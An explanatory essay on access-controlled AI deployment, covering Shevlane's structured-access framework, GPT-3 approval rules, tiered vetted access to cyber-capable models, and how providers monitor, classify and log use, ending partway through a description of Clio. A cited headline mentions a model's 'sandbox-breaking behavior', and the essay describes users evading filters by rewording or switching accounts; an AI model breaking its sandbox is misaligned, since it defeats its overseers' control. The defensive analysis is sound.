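# Why Access-Controlled AI Deployment Depends on Knowing How Models Are Used

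## What access-controlled deployment is

In access-controlled deployment, a developer keeps an AI model on servers it controls and limits who may use the model and how. Users send requests to the model through an interface that the developer also controls. The main alternative is to publish the model as a file, which anyone can then copy and run.

That file holds the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model has billions of them, and together they determine what output the model produces for a given input. Anyone who has the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model without further permission. They can also change how it behaves by training it a little more on new examples, which is called fine-tuning.

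A hosted model's weights stay on the developer's servers. People use the model through a website or an app, and programs use it through an application programming interface (API). A program sends text and a key that identifies an account, and the servers run the model on the text and return the output. OpenAI opened an API to its GPT-3 language models in June 2020 and described it as a "text in, text out" interface.

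Up to three parties take part in such an exchange. The provider is the company that runs the model, and is usually its developer too. The customer holds the account with the provider. The end user is the person or program whose request reaches the model through the customer. If a software firm builds a mathematics tutor on a hosted model, the firm is the customer and a pupil who asks the tutor a question is the end user. The provider has a contract with the firm and may never learn that the pupil exists.

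### Shevlane's framework

*Structured Access* (2022), by the Oxford researcher Toby Shevlane, gave this approach its name. Users get controlled, arm's-length interaction with a model instead of a copy of it. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building, and to laboratories that print DNA to order. The laboratories sell what their machines produce, and they must screen each order in case the sequence could be used to build a weapon.

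Shevlane observes that a model's weights are both information, which people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool, which can write essays or sort social media posts when run on the right hardware. Publishing the weights gives away both, but a developer who hosts the model can let people use the tool without giving them the information they would need to rebuild it.

He divides the controls that make this possible into two categories. One is use controls, which limit how people may use the model and can be software-level or procedural. Software-level use controls are built into the system, such as training that keeps the model from learning a dangerous ability, or a filter on its outputs. Procedural use controls are part of the rules for getting access. A developer that does not want its language model making medical diagnoses could apply a software-level control by removing medical text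 from the training data, or a procedural control by vetting users and turning away anyone who plans to use the model for diagnosis. Google's Vision API, a cloud service for analysing images, combined the two. Its facial recognition worked only on a particular set of celebrities, and Google limited who could use the feature.

The other category is controls on modification and reproduction. Without these, users can remove the use controls. They can retrain a published model to learn an ability that the developer left out. If the developer has also published the training code, they can rerun the training without the penalty for unsafe behaviour. Anyone who reproduces the model can also share it without the vetting that procedural controls require. Shevlane concludes that a developer who wants any use control to last must also stop users from altering or rebuilding the model.

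Shevlane thinks developers can't avoid all this by publishing most of a model and holding back the dangerous part. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers built in 2019. They worried that its replies were often offensive, so they released the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The model didn't work as released, but users who found a substitute for the missing code online had a fully working chatbot. Shevlane grants that people willing to go to that trouble may be more responsible than average, but he calls this a very imprecise and insecure way to control use.

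The knowledge needed to run a language model for good purposes is the same knowledge needed to run it for bad ones, so no partial disclosure enables only the good uses. By contrast, a government can disclose how many warheads it has and keep their locations secret, because these are separate facts. Shevlane adds that a developer cannot take back information it has released or stop recipients from passing it on. He sees the same difficulty in separating good uses from bad ones with OpenAI's GPT-2. OpenAI at first released only the smaller versions, expecting them to write less convincing fake news, but they were also worse at nearly everything else.

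DialoGPT is a weak test in one respect, since the missing code was easy to replace. Model weights are much harder to replace. But if a developer withholds them, the public can't use the model unless the developer hosts it, which is the arrangement Shevlane recommends.

### Why the cloud and not a local copy

Structured access does not strictly require a cloud service. A developer can ship a model to users' own machines and try to restrict how they use or modify it. Shevlane reviews several methods. One is to distil the model into a smaller, simpler network, which hides the original design and is hard to fine-tune. Another adds extra weights that make performance collapse if anyone changes them. A third encrypts the weights so that the model works well only with a secret key. Expiring software licences could also let the developer withdraw access later. Shevlane still calls this approach "an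 uphill struggle", because the software runs on someone else's computer, where the developer cannot directly monitor what happens. He accepts it where there is no alternative, as in a self-driving car that cannot rely on an internet connection.

Cloud deployment gives the developer many more ways to control how a model is used. The developer can write rules that distinguish one purpose from another without building the distinction into the model, and can cut off accounts that break them. It can also give different classes of user different levels of access, cap the number of requests, change the rules as it learns more, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful.

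Shevlane's best illustration is a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions. The customer's application places each end user's question inside a template that contains a few worked examples. In two of them a mathematics question gets an answer, and in another a question about the 1996 US presidential election gets a polite refusal. The customer hopes the model will continue the pattern. The provider can see the incoming prompts and could notice if the customer loosened the template.

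Hosting a model does not fully prevent copying, because someone can train a new model on its outputs. Shevlane calls this model stealing, and the industry now mostly calls it distillation. He suggests limiting it with a quota on requests. It was still a problem in November 2026, when Goel reported in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that the AI company Anthropic had introduced its strongest protections yet against such attacks. Hosting is also expensive, and Shevlane worries about academic laboratories that cannot afford it. He raises the idea of a shared platform that would host many developers' models, with expert staff deciding who gets access to what.

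One objection to access-controlled deployment is that it concentrates power in the developer, which has a commercial interest in the decisions it makes. Shevlane replies that open release distributes less power than people suppose. It lets each user do as they like with the model but gives nobody a say over how others use it, and institutions that already have legal authority or money may benefit most. He notes that making handcuffs widely available does not spread the power to make arrests. This is a fair reply to the claim that publishing weights is democratic in itself, but it does not make the developer's decisions accountable. Shevlane acknowledges this and wants governments or independent bodies to set standards for who gets access to what.

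### The GPT-3 rules, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI's API was already a working example of access-controlled deployment when Shevlane wrote. OpenAI launched it as a private beta and limited it to "approved customers and use cases". The company gave three reasons for not publishing the models: revenue, the cost and difficulty of running such large models, and the ability to respond to misuse that it could not predict. A customer's application had to pass a production review before it could go live. OpenAI asked whether it currently supported the use, how open-ended and risky the application was, how the customer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users were.

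According to *Going live*, a chapter in Packt's handbook for GPT-3 developers, an application counted as live if it served outputs to more than five people, including colleagues. A developer who exceeded that number without approval risked losing their API key immediately and without warning.

OpenAI sorted uses into those it generally considered safe, those it disallowed and those it judged case by case. Shevlane's examples are extracting keywords from a passage, sending spam, and writing social media posts. The working guidelines went into more detail:

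- A tool that answered questions only from a file its developer supplied counted as "Almost-always approvable", though Packt's *Exploring GPT-3* warned readers that this was no guarantee.
- OpenAI "sometimes" approved summarisers, if the input was no longer than a paragraph (150 tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes) and the developer ran OpenAI's content filter. The forum thread *Confused with the use case guideline* preserves the wording.
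- OpenAI disallowed applications that misled end users into thinking a human had written the text, as a reply to Harish, in *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?*, pointed out.

A developer asked whether the summariser rule's 150-token limit applied to everything a user submitted or to each API call. The developer came away believing that an application could split a 600-token passage into four calls and still be approvable. On that reading, the rule limited the size of each request but not the size of the whole task.

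Most of these controls lasted little more than two years. AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021) noted that OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021 but kept reviewing applications before launch. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies*, OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval of submitted applications on 25 October 2022, and stopped requiring them to register applications at all on 9 November. It said it would look for violations with "a combination of automated and manual methods". OpenAI now relied on what it could observe after launch rather than on asking every customer in advance. This made a point from that June more important in practice. Summarising Shevlane's chapter in *Structured access to AI capabilities*, Krueger (2022) had said that structured access works only if companies can track and understand how people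 use their models.

### The range in late 2026

Providers now run several of these arrangements side by side, sometimes on the same weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, describes one model offered under two names. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations with a beneficial use in those fields can apply for Mythos through a verification programme.

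| Arrangement | What the user gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General API access | Answers to most requests, under the provider's usage rules | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Public model with some capabilities refused | The strongest model, minus certain subjects | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Vetted access | Some or all of the withheld capabilities, after approval | Claude Mythos 5.2; GPT-6 Cyber |
| Downloadable weights | A copy to run and modify | DialoGPT (2019) |

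Fable uses classifiers, automated systems that label requests as harmful or harmless, to decide what to refuse. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), they block penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), the writing of exploits, and most biology research. A less capable model answers the blocked requests instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. When Anthropic first split a model this way, it said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes block harmless requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and maintains that the protection is just as robust.

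OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two tiers of Daybreak, the company's scheme for vetted users. Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for security work, and Red gives them models that OpenAI trained specifically for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presented the newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November as a model for finding and validating exploitable vulnerabilities. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that only a small number of approved customers would have it at first. The company's announcement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), mentions "select Daybreak Red customers" and wider access over time.

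The differences between the table's rows are mostly a matter of degree. Opus 5.5 has its own safeguards, which Anthropic had to disable to measure how well the model finds software flaws. A ​single setting can separate a public model from a vetted one. In OpenAI's coding app, Codex, approved users flip a toggle to get fewer refusals. According to OpenAI's help pages, a request to GPT-6.1 Terra gets the standard safeguards if the programmer leaves out the field that names the access programme. Claude Enterprise customers outside the Cyber Verification Program can still use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks the fixes. Here Anthropic restricts the task instead of checking the customer's credentials, much as OpenAI once favoured GPT-3 applications with a narrow scope. Only downloadable weights are clearly different, because the provider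 can no longer control access or safeguards once they are downloaded.

### Who is asking, what is asked, and what it is for

A use control can depend on who the user is, what they request, or what they want the answer for. In its 2020 production review, OpenAI considered all three by asking who the end users were, how open-ended the application was, and whether OpenAI supported the use. Daybreak's reviewers weigh identity and trust, risk, the intended use, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

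Each question needs different evidence. A provider can find out who holds an account by checking documents before the first request arrives, although this reveals little about the account holder's own end users. It can find out what someone is asking by running a classifier over the text. But the answer is mostly used later and on other people's computers, so at the time of the request the provider often has only the customer's statement of what it is for.

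Knowing what a user asked for is also a poor substitute for knowing who they are or what they will do with the answer. A request for a working exploit can look the same whether it comes from an engineer testing a patch or from an attacker. Fable's classifiers assess the request, so they block both. The verification programme for Mythos assesses the applicant and approves the engineer, but a verified engineer can still use the exploit on a system whose owner never agreed to a test.

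## Why rules about use need knowledge of use

Krueger and Shevlane both connect access control to knowledge of use, but Krueger makes the stronger claim. Krueger, a consultant at Accenture, argues that structured access cannot work unless the provider has "an effective means of tracking and understanding" use. He compares this task to fraud detection and warns that it could become a significant problem for a provider with hundreds of thousands of end users.

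Shevlane said that a developer can enforce rules such as OpenAI's ban on using GPT-3 for spam because it "can monitor how users are interacting with the model and block access" for those who break them. On this view, monitoring is a condition for enforcing rules of conduct. Krueger makes it a condition for structured access as a whole. Shevlane's narrower claim is easier to defend, because structured access also includes controls that don't depend on anyone's conduct, such as leaving a dangerous ability out of the model.

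In either case, the provider needs visibility, which is the ability to observe use, connect it across requests and attribute it to someone. A provider may have only part of this. It might scan every request but keep no record, or count an account's requests without reading them.

### The argument and the mathematics chatbot

The argument for the narrower claim has four steps:

1. Some rules concern what users do after they have gained access.
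2. To enforce such a rule, the provider must detect violations.
3. To detect violations, it must observe use.
4. To punish a violation, it must attribute the violation to someone.

Shevlane's example of a mathematics chatbot is a good test of these steps. OpenAI's documentation indicated that a GPT-3 chatbot limited to mathematics would probably be acceptable, but the company wanted to keep customers from building open-ended ones. Suppose OpenAI approves a customer's mathematics tutor, and over the next few months it becomes a chatbot that will discuss anything. The customer may have deleted the part of the template that shows the model declining a question about politics. Or the customer may have changed nothing, and the model may answer pupils' questions about other subjects because a few examples make refusal more likely but don't guarantee it.

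The rule against open-ended chat applies to how the model is used after access is granted. The tutor worked as promised on the day of the review, but no inspection that day could have shown what the template would contain six months later.

To enforce the rule, the provider has to distinguish customers who break it from customers who keep it, so that it can treat them differently. It can sometimes avoid this by making the violation impossible. If the provider stored the template on its own servers and added it to each request, the customer couldn't delete any of it. But that replaces the rule with a software-level control, and the model might still answer a pupil who asked about history. Many customers would keep the rule without enforcement because a mathematics tutor is all they want to sell, so an unenforced rule may still be worth having, but it doesn't stop the other customers from breaking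 it.

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving cyber defenders preferential access to AI, recommends that developers monitor the volume, frequency and timing of requests, as well as login attempts and the use of access keys. From such records, the provider might learn that the tutor's traffic had doubled, or that someone was using its key from an unfamiliar place, but it could not tell whether a long conversation was about geometry or loneliness. A person or a program has to examine the text to find that out. The provider can tell from one prompt that the customer has cut the template, but if the template is intact, it must look at the pupils' questions and the model's answers.

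A provider can learn about a violation from a newspaper or from the customer. The game designer Jason Rohrer built a service called Project December on GPT-3. Its chatbot, Samantha, was open-ended, and users could create their own versions. One man made a version that imitated his dead fiancée. According to Futurism, OpenAI raised its concerns days after the *San Francisco Chronicle* published an article about him, and Rohrer had also contacted the company to ask for more bandwidth. Such sources are poor substitutes for monitoring, because reporters ignore most applications and a customer running a scam avoids publicity. OpenAI evidently did not want to depend on them. NDTV reported that the company told Rohrer to dilute the project or shut it down, and asked him to insert an automated monitoring tool. He refused, and in 2021 OpenAI ended his access.

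OpenAI could carry out that sanction because it knew which customer was responsible. An API key would be enough to identify the firm behind the mathematics tutor, and if the firm had loosened the template, closing its account would be a reasonable response. But if three pupils had got the model to answer questions on other subjects, closing the account would punish the firm and all its other pupils. To act against those three alone, the provider would need an identifier for each pupil or the firm's cooperation. A provider can block a single answer without knowing who asked for it, and can close an account without knowing anyone's legal name, although it may then not recognise the same person when they open another.

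### What it costs to be caught

An invented example shows how detection and sanctions work together. Suppose a provider catches each harmful request with probability q. When it catches one, it blocks the answer and closes the account, and the user pays a price c for a new account. For each success, the user has on average q/(1 − q) failures, so the cost per success is:

c × q/(1 − q)

If an account costs $10 and q is 0.2, the provider blocks one attempt in five. The user loses one account for every four successes, so each success costs $2.50. If q is 0.01, the user loses one account for every 99 successes, and each success costs about 10 cents.

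Whether $2.50 deters anyone depends on what a success is worth to them. It would make spam unprofitable, but it would hardly matter to a thief who needs one working exploit. If the provider can't detect misuse, q is zero and misuse costs nothing, however expensive the accounts are. If accounts are free and easy to replace, c is zero, and a user who is caught loses only the time it takes to try again.

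### Musser's model of influence operations

The Georgetown University researcher Micah Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, worked out a fuller version of this calculation for propagandists who post on social media. He compares paying people to write posts with paying people to review posts that a language model has generated. His model has seven main variables:

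| Variable | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| w | A worker's hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 |
| L | Posts a worker can write in an hour | 5 to 25 |
| α | How many times faster it is to generate and review a post than to write one | 2 to 10 |
| IC | Computing cost of generating a post | $0.0006 to $0.024 |
| p | Share of generated posts that are usable | Varies by scenario |
| λ | Chance that the provider detects misuse, per generated post | Varies by scenario |
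| P | Cost to the propagandist of each detection | 0.5 to 2 hours' wages; $6.84 on average |

Musser took the wages and writing speeds from job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations. Because the ranges are wide, he ran the calculation with 10,000 random combinations of values.

A post written by a person costs w/L, or 44 cents on average. A usable post from a language model costs (w/αL + IC)/p, since the propagandist has to generate and review 1/p posts to get one. On average, using the model starts to save money when a quarter of its posts are usable. If 75% are usable, a campaign of ten million posts saves about $3 million, with a 95% interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

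Monitoring adds an expected λP to the cost of every generated post, where λ is the probability of detection and P is the cost of being detected. Musser assumes that the provider closes the account after a detection, and that a worker then spends between half an hour and two hours regaining access. The propagandist keeps the posts already generated.

Monitoring makes little difference if the provider detects less than about 0.1% of posts. The propagandist's costs rise as detection improves from 0.1% to 1%. Somewhere between 1% and 10%, going back to human writers becomes cheaper, and better detection beyond that point doesn't raise the propagandist's costs further. For a model whose posts are usable 75% of the time, Musser estimates this threshold at about 4%, with a 95% interval from 0.9% to 12%.

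These percentages apply to each post, so even small ones add up. At the midpoints of Musser's ranges, a worker gets through 90 generated posts an hour. The worker would then lose an account about every 11 hours at a detection rate of 0.1%, and about every 17 minutes at a rate of 4%.

The penalty matters as much as the detection rate. Musser notes that if the penalty is zero, detection cannot deter misuse. In one scenario, he compares GPT-4, which then required a $20 monthly subscription, with the free GPT-3.5. He assumes that all of GPT-4's posts are usable and 85% of GPT-3.5's are. Losing a GPT-4 account costs $20 more, so the propagandist switches to GPT-3.5 once the provider detects at least 0.09% of posts.

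So far the propagandist's only alternative to a monitored model has been human writers. If an open-weight model is available, monitoring can add no more to the propagandist's costs than switching to that model would. Musser considers a case where both models produce usable posts more than half the time and the open one performs 90% as well as the hosted one. A detection rate of about 0.2% would be enough to make the propagandist switch, and monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts.

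Musser's sensitivity analysis gives a higher ceiling of $740,000 when 70% of the open model's posts are usable, apparently compared with 75% of the hosted model's. This is puzzling, because a smaller gap between the models should produce a lower ceiling. Putting his average values into his formula gives roughly $100,000. All three figures are well below the $3 million that monitoring could cost the propagandist if there were no open model.

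At least one real operation has used models that no provider monitors. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes a Russian network that set up more than 300 websites in 2025, including fake local newspapers. The security company found evidence that the network generated articles with uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own machines instead of relying on Western providers. This fits Musser's prediction, but it doesn't show that the network was trying to escape monitoring.

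Users could also switch to a host that monitors less. *Asymmetry by Design* notes that competing developers have a commercial incentive to offer access with less monitoring or data retention, because users may prefer it. One provider's monitoring is therefore less effective if another offers a similar model without it.

Musser's model covers only the cost of producing text, and running a network of fake accounts can cost more. It also assumes that propagandists choose the cheapest method. Musser doubts that they always do, and mentions Twitter accounts that posted ChatGPT's standard refusal messages, which suggests that their operators were using a monitored model. Monitoring might catch careless operators like these even if careful ones switch to unmonitored models.

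### Vetting customers in advance

One objection is that a provider can vet its customers well and then leave them alone. Vetting does keep out applicants with a bad record or an unacceptable plan, and it requires no knowledge of use. It also makes an account more valuable. A firm that spent weeks getting approval has more to lose than someone who signed up with a new email address, so vetting raises c in the invented example.

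But a high c deters only users who think the provider might catch them. Vetting also concerns the applicant's plans, which can change, and it doesn't cover the customer's end users or anyone who steals the customer's key. The mathematics tutor would have passed any review OpenAI could have held on the first day.

OpenAI's move from advance review to monitoring seems to support the same conclusion. In March 2023, a spokesperson told TechCrunch (*Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*) that the company had approved the overwhelming majority of applications and that its monitoring had improved significantly over the previous year. The high approval rate suggests that the review rejected few applications, although it may have discouraged bad applicants from applying. TechCrunch also pointed out that automation would let OpenAI approve more applications while it was under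 pressure to make a profit. The change therefore shows that monitoring was easier to expand than advance review, but it is only weak evidence that monitoring was better at preventing misuse.

Vetting has since returned for the most capable models. According to Tech Brew, the US government was reportedly approving access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 "customer by customer" in 2026, while a small group of partners tested a preview. Even vetting this careful doesn't show what customers do after approval. *Asymmetry by Design* treats monitoring as part of a selective access scheme because it helps developers detect unauthorised use and improve their access controls. It suggests that developers could require users of higher-risk models to opt in to enhanced monitoring.

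### Refusing requests in real time

Another objection is that the provider needs no records if it can stop harmful requests as they arrive. A classifier can block a request and discard the text without the provider needing to know who sent it. For requests that are harmful whoever makes them, blocking is better than punishing the sender afterwards, because it prevents the harm.

Such a filter still requires visibility, but only while it checks the request. A blocked user can try again without penalty. If a filter stops 90% of attempts and each attempt has an independent chance of getting through, the user needs ten attempts on average, which a program could make in a minute. Real attempts aren't independent, and a filter may block the same wording every time, but then the user learns to change the wording. A provider that counted blocked requests for each account could notice the repeated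 failures and close the account.

Some harmful requests also look harmless. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) warns that people can phrase surveillance requests as neutral technical questions about infrastructure, code or data analysis, and that classifiers trained on openly harmful language may miss them. The study also urges providers to look for replies that sound like refusals but contain useful instructions. A provider that keeps no replies is unlikely to find these in real use, although it can still run its own tests.

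*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates output filtering against twelve combinations of an adversary's role and capability, and finds it adequate in two, partly adequate in five and inadequate in five. No other enforcement method in the review was inadequate in as many cases, though some applied to only half of the combinations.

So real-time refusal suits rules about content, such as a ban on instructions for making a nerve agent. It is much less useful for the rule against open-ended chat. A classifier could block any question that isn't about mathematics, but the provider would have to specify which customer's requests that rule covers, because a pupil using a history tutor may ask about the 1996 election without breaking any rule.

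### Removing the capability

A provider might also avoid the problem by offering a model that can't do the harmful task. The provider then has no reason to ask what users intend. If Shevlane's developer succeeds in removing medical knowledge from a language model, it doesn't need to watch for people using the model for diagnosis.

This control can be very strong because it works on every user, including those the provider has never identified. It also doesn't have to remove a capability completely. In Musser's model, training a language model to refuse propaganda lowers p, the share of usable posts, and the propagandist gains nothing on average once p falls below 0.25.

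Removing a capability also hurts ordinary uses, as with the smaller versions of GPT-2. A model without medical knowledge couldn't help a nursing student revise. Removal is practical if the capability is narrow and few people have a good use for it. Otherwise the provider must either deny it to everyone or give it to some users and then trust them or check how they use it.

Contract limits can also depend on purpose. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* cites OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of War as a sign that providers may try to use contract terms and cloud-only deployment to enforce limits such as a ban on mass domestic surveillance. A model that can search large collections of records can do so for a permitted investigation or a forbidden one. OpenAI could remove the ability to search, but that would also prevent the permitted use.

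### Which controls need visibility

Some ways of enforcing rules on models work without monitoring. Ansari divides twenty ways of governing models in use into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and writes that enforcement and verification "depend on monitoring evidence to operate", which is too broad. His enforcement methods include sandboxing, which confines a model's tools to an isolated environment and works whether or not anyone records what the model does. Rate limits, another of his methods, require a count of each account's requests but not their content. A provider can also switch off a deployment without monitoring it, but needs some evidence of misuse to know when to do so.

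The amount of visibility a control requires depends on what triggers it:

| Control | What the provider must know about use |
|---|---|
| Removing a capability before release | Nothing |
| Checking an applicant's identity before access | Nothing |
| Refusing a harmful request | The content of that request or its answer |
| Limiting the number of requests | A count for each account |
| Closing an account that breaks a rule | What the account did |
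| Keeping a banned person out | What the account did, and who was behind it |
| Forbidding a particular end use | What someone did with the output |

Krueger's claim is therefore too strong for the controls at the top of the table, which can work without tracking anyone. It holds for rules that leave a capability available but forbid some uses of it. Even a provider with a complete record of requests and who made them may be unable to enforce a ban on a particular end use, because the forbidden act may happen where the provider can't observe it.

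## How providers record and examine use

A provider can examine nearly everything that happens on its own servers, but it can't track an output after it reaches someone else's computer. OpenAI and Anthropic both check requests as they arrive, store records of them, analyse the records later and have people review some of the results.

### One request, from key to ban

Suppose a program sends a hosted model a request for a script that tries a list of passwords on a login page. The person behind the request could be an engineer testing her own company's website or a thief trying to break into someone else's.

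The provider's server first checks the API key to determine which account it belongs to and which models that account may use. This check can't distinguish a stolen key from one used by its owner, and if the account belongs to a firm with its own users, the key identifies only the firm.

Next, classifiers examine the request. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company prompts or fine-tunes its Claude models to detect particular violations. Several of these classifiers can run on the same conversation at once, each checking for a different kind of harm. Images that users upload to Anthropic's own products also go through hash matching, which computes a short code from the file and compares it with the codes of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes similar real-time checks on text, images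 and audio.

A classifier needs the text and a definition of the violation, and it has to be fast and cheap to run. Anthropic's, for example, must process trillions of tokens. Even a real-time check on traffic patterns can add 5 to 20 milliseconds to each request, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *API Usage Pattern Monitoring*. A classifier could recognise that a script is for guessing passwords, but it couldn't determine who owns the login page the script targets. Hash matching very reliably identifies images that are already in the database, but it can't detect new ones.

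The provider then decides how to respond based on how serious the possible harm is and how much it trusts the classifier. Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt, the text that tells a model how to behave in a conversation, so that Claude explains how to defend a login page instead of writing the script. In a narrow set of cases, it stops Claude from responding at all. Fable passes blocked requests to a weaker model. If the classifier misses a harmful request, the user gets an answer that the provider can't take back.

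Users may not know that any of this has happened. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in June that Anthropic would start telling people when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns. With that notice, the engineer learns why her answer was poor and can apply for vetted access, but the thief also learns that he needs to change his wording.

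The server records each exchange so that it can be analysed later, with more time and context. Anthropic monitors cyber misuse and Claude's use of computer desktops through hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries across the whole account. This can reveal misuse that no single request shows. Staff also look for unusual spikes in activity and compare the company's data with industry reports and hacker forums. However, a summary may omit an important detail, and the Turing Institute warns that skilled adversaries can make their traffic look normal.

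A human reviewer needs the flagged conversation, enough of what came before it, and the rule that the user may have broken. If the thief lied to the model about working for the website's owner, the reviewer sees the same lie and may believe it too. Reviewers also miss most of what the automated systems miss, though some cases reach them through user reports. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a system that combines such reports with automated detection.

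If the reviewer finds a violation, the provider can warn the user, or suspend or close the account. To do this, it needs to know which account the violation came from, and it may miss the same person's other accounts.

Staff can also use their findings to correct the rules. At Anthropic this may mean rewriting a system prompt or changing a reward model, which scores a model's answers during training. To make good corrections, staff need to know which harmless requests the system blocked and which harmful ones it let through.

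### What the logs contain and who may read them

In its developer documentation, OpenAI distinguishes abuse-monitoring logs from application state, the data a feature needs to work, such as a saved conversation. By default, the company generates abuse-monitoring logs for all use of its API and keeps them for up to 30 days. These logs may contain prompts, responses and information derived from them, such as classifier outputs. OpenAI can keep the logs longer if the law requires it, or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or someone else from harm. It doesn't train its models on API data unless the customer opts in.

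The 30-day retention period doesn't apply to everything. OpenAI's retention table lists no period for audio transcription or for the moderation service that customers use to check text. OpenAI keeps conversations saved through its conversations service until the customer deletes them. It can also approve customers for arrangements that keep their content out of the abuse-monitoring logs, including zero data retention (ZDR), but it still scans their images and files for CSAM. If a classifier flags an image as possible CSAM, OpenAI keeps it for manual review.

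A 30-day window limits what a late investigation can find. If the thief got his script on 15 April and his victim traced the attack to OpenAI on 1 June, the company would have deleted the exchange about two weeks earlier unless it had found a reason to keep it.

Anthropic has published more about who may read what it stores, at least for its most capable models. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets out a policy that took effect on 9 June 2026 and applies to Mythos-class models, including Fable. Anthropic keeps these models' prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offers them, then deletes the data unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. It has since exempted some organisations from this retention. By default, no Anthropic staff can read the conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can gain access through a controlled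 route, for example when an automated system flags a conversation for potential harm. Anthropic says the system records each access in a tamper-proof log, which reviewers can't suppress.

An access log makes it hard for a reviewer to hide that they read a conversation for a bad reason from whoever checks the log, but it can't stop them from reading it. Customers mostly have to trust that someone at Anthropic checks the log. Eligible organisations can get their own audit logs and manage the encryption keys for their data.

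### Tracking and understanding

Krueger wrote of "tracking and understanding" use, and a provider can track use without understanding it. Tracking produces records, such as which prompt an account sent, when it was sent, and what reply the account received. Understanding means interpreting those records correctly. Even with a complete log of the password request, the provider would still have to decide whether the request came from the engineer or the thief.

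OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) shows how investigators can connect usage records to activity outside a provider's service. OpenAI banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts. Records from the first contained prompts in Simplified Chinese that asked for English comments, written as if by Americans, complaining that data centres were raising electricity prices. The users connected through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. OpenAI also found the comments on X, posted by accounts that were probably fake.

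From this and other evidence, OpenAI inferred that the operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. It helped that the operators had asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which described their objectives and how to avoid detection on social media. Investigators would have much less to interpret if operators kept such documents off ChatGPT. Prompts from the second cluster contained terms associated with China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution the users belonged to.

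### Why most flags are false

Investigations like this take time, so a provider can carry out only a limited number. It relies heavily on classifiers to choose what to investigate, but even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false flags when harmful requests are rare.

Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, 100 of them harmful. Its classifier flags 95% of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the harmless ones. The provider then sends the flagged requests to a second stage, perhaps a larger and slower model, which keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

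| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 95 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Kept by the second stage | About 86 | About 100 | 46% |

In general, if b is the share of requests that are harmful, s the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches and f the share of harmless requests that it flags, the share of flags that are correct is:

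s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

When harmful requests are very rare, a classifier's false positive rate affects the accuracy of its flags far more than the share of harmful requests it catches. Suppose 100 of about 10 million requests are harmful. A classifier that caught all 100 but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless requests would be right in only about 1% of its flags. Halving the false positive rate to 0.05% would leave about 5,000 false flags and nearly double the share that are correct.

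If the provider closed an account for every flag from the first stage, it would act on about 105 harmless requests for each harmful one. Having people review the flags instead, at five minutes each, would take about 840 hours. The second stage cuts this to about 15 hours but misses nine or ten of the harmful requests that the classifier caught. The five harmful requests that the classifier missed never reach the second stage.

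The calculation assumes that the second stage is good at recognising the first stage's mistakes. If both stages are similar models, they may make the same mistakes, such as flagging a harmless question about network security as an attack. If the second stage kept 20% of the false flags instead of 1%, the reviewers would read about 2,000 false flags and only 86 true ones.

The Turing Institute's guide says that false-positive rates in anomaly detection are often 20% to 40% and warns that reviewers can become less effective when they receive too many alerts. It doesn't define the rate. If it means the share of harmless requests that trigger an alert, 10 million harmless requests would produce two to four million false alerts. If it means the share of alerts that are false, the rate would be much lower than at either stage in the example.

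A provider can tolerate more mistakes when it refuses requests than when it closes accounts. Most people who are wrongly refused an answer can rephrase the question, but a firm whose account is wrongly closed may lose the product it built on the model.

### Clio

Classifiers detect violations that someone has already defined. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic built to find uses it hadn't anticipated, without people reading the conversations. It has five steps:

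1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants. It has instructions to omit private information, so a chat about a bill from a named hospital might become "the user wants to dispute a medical bill". The software computes simpler attributes directly, such as the number of messages.
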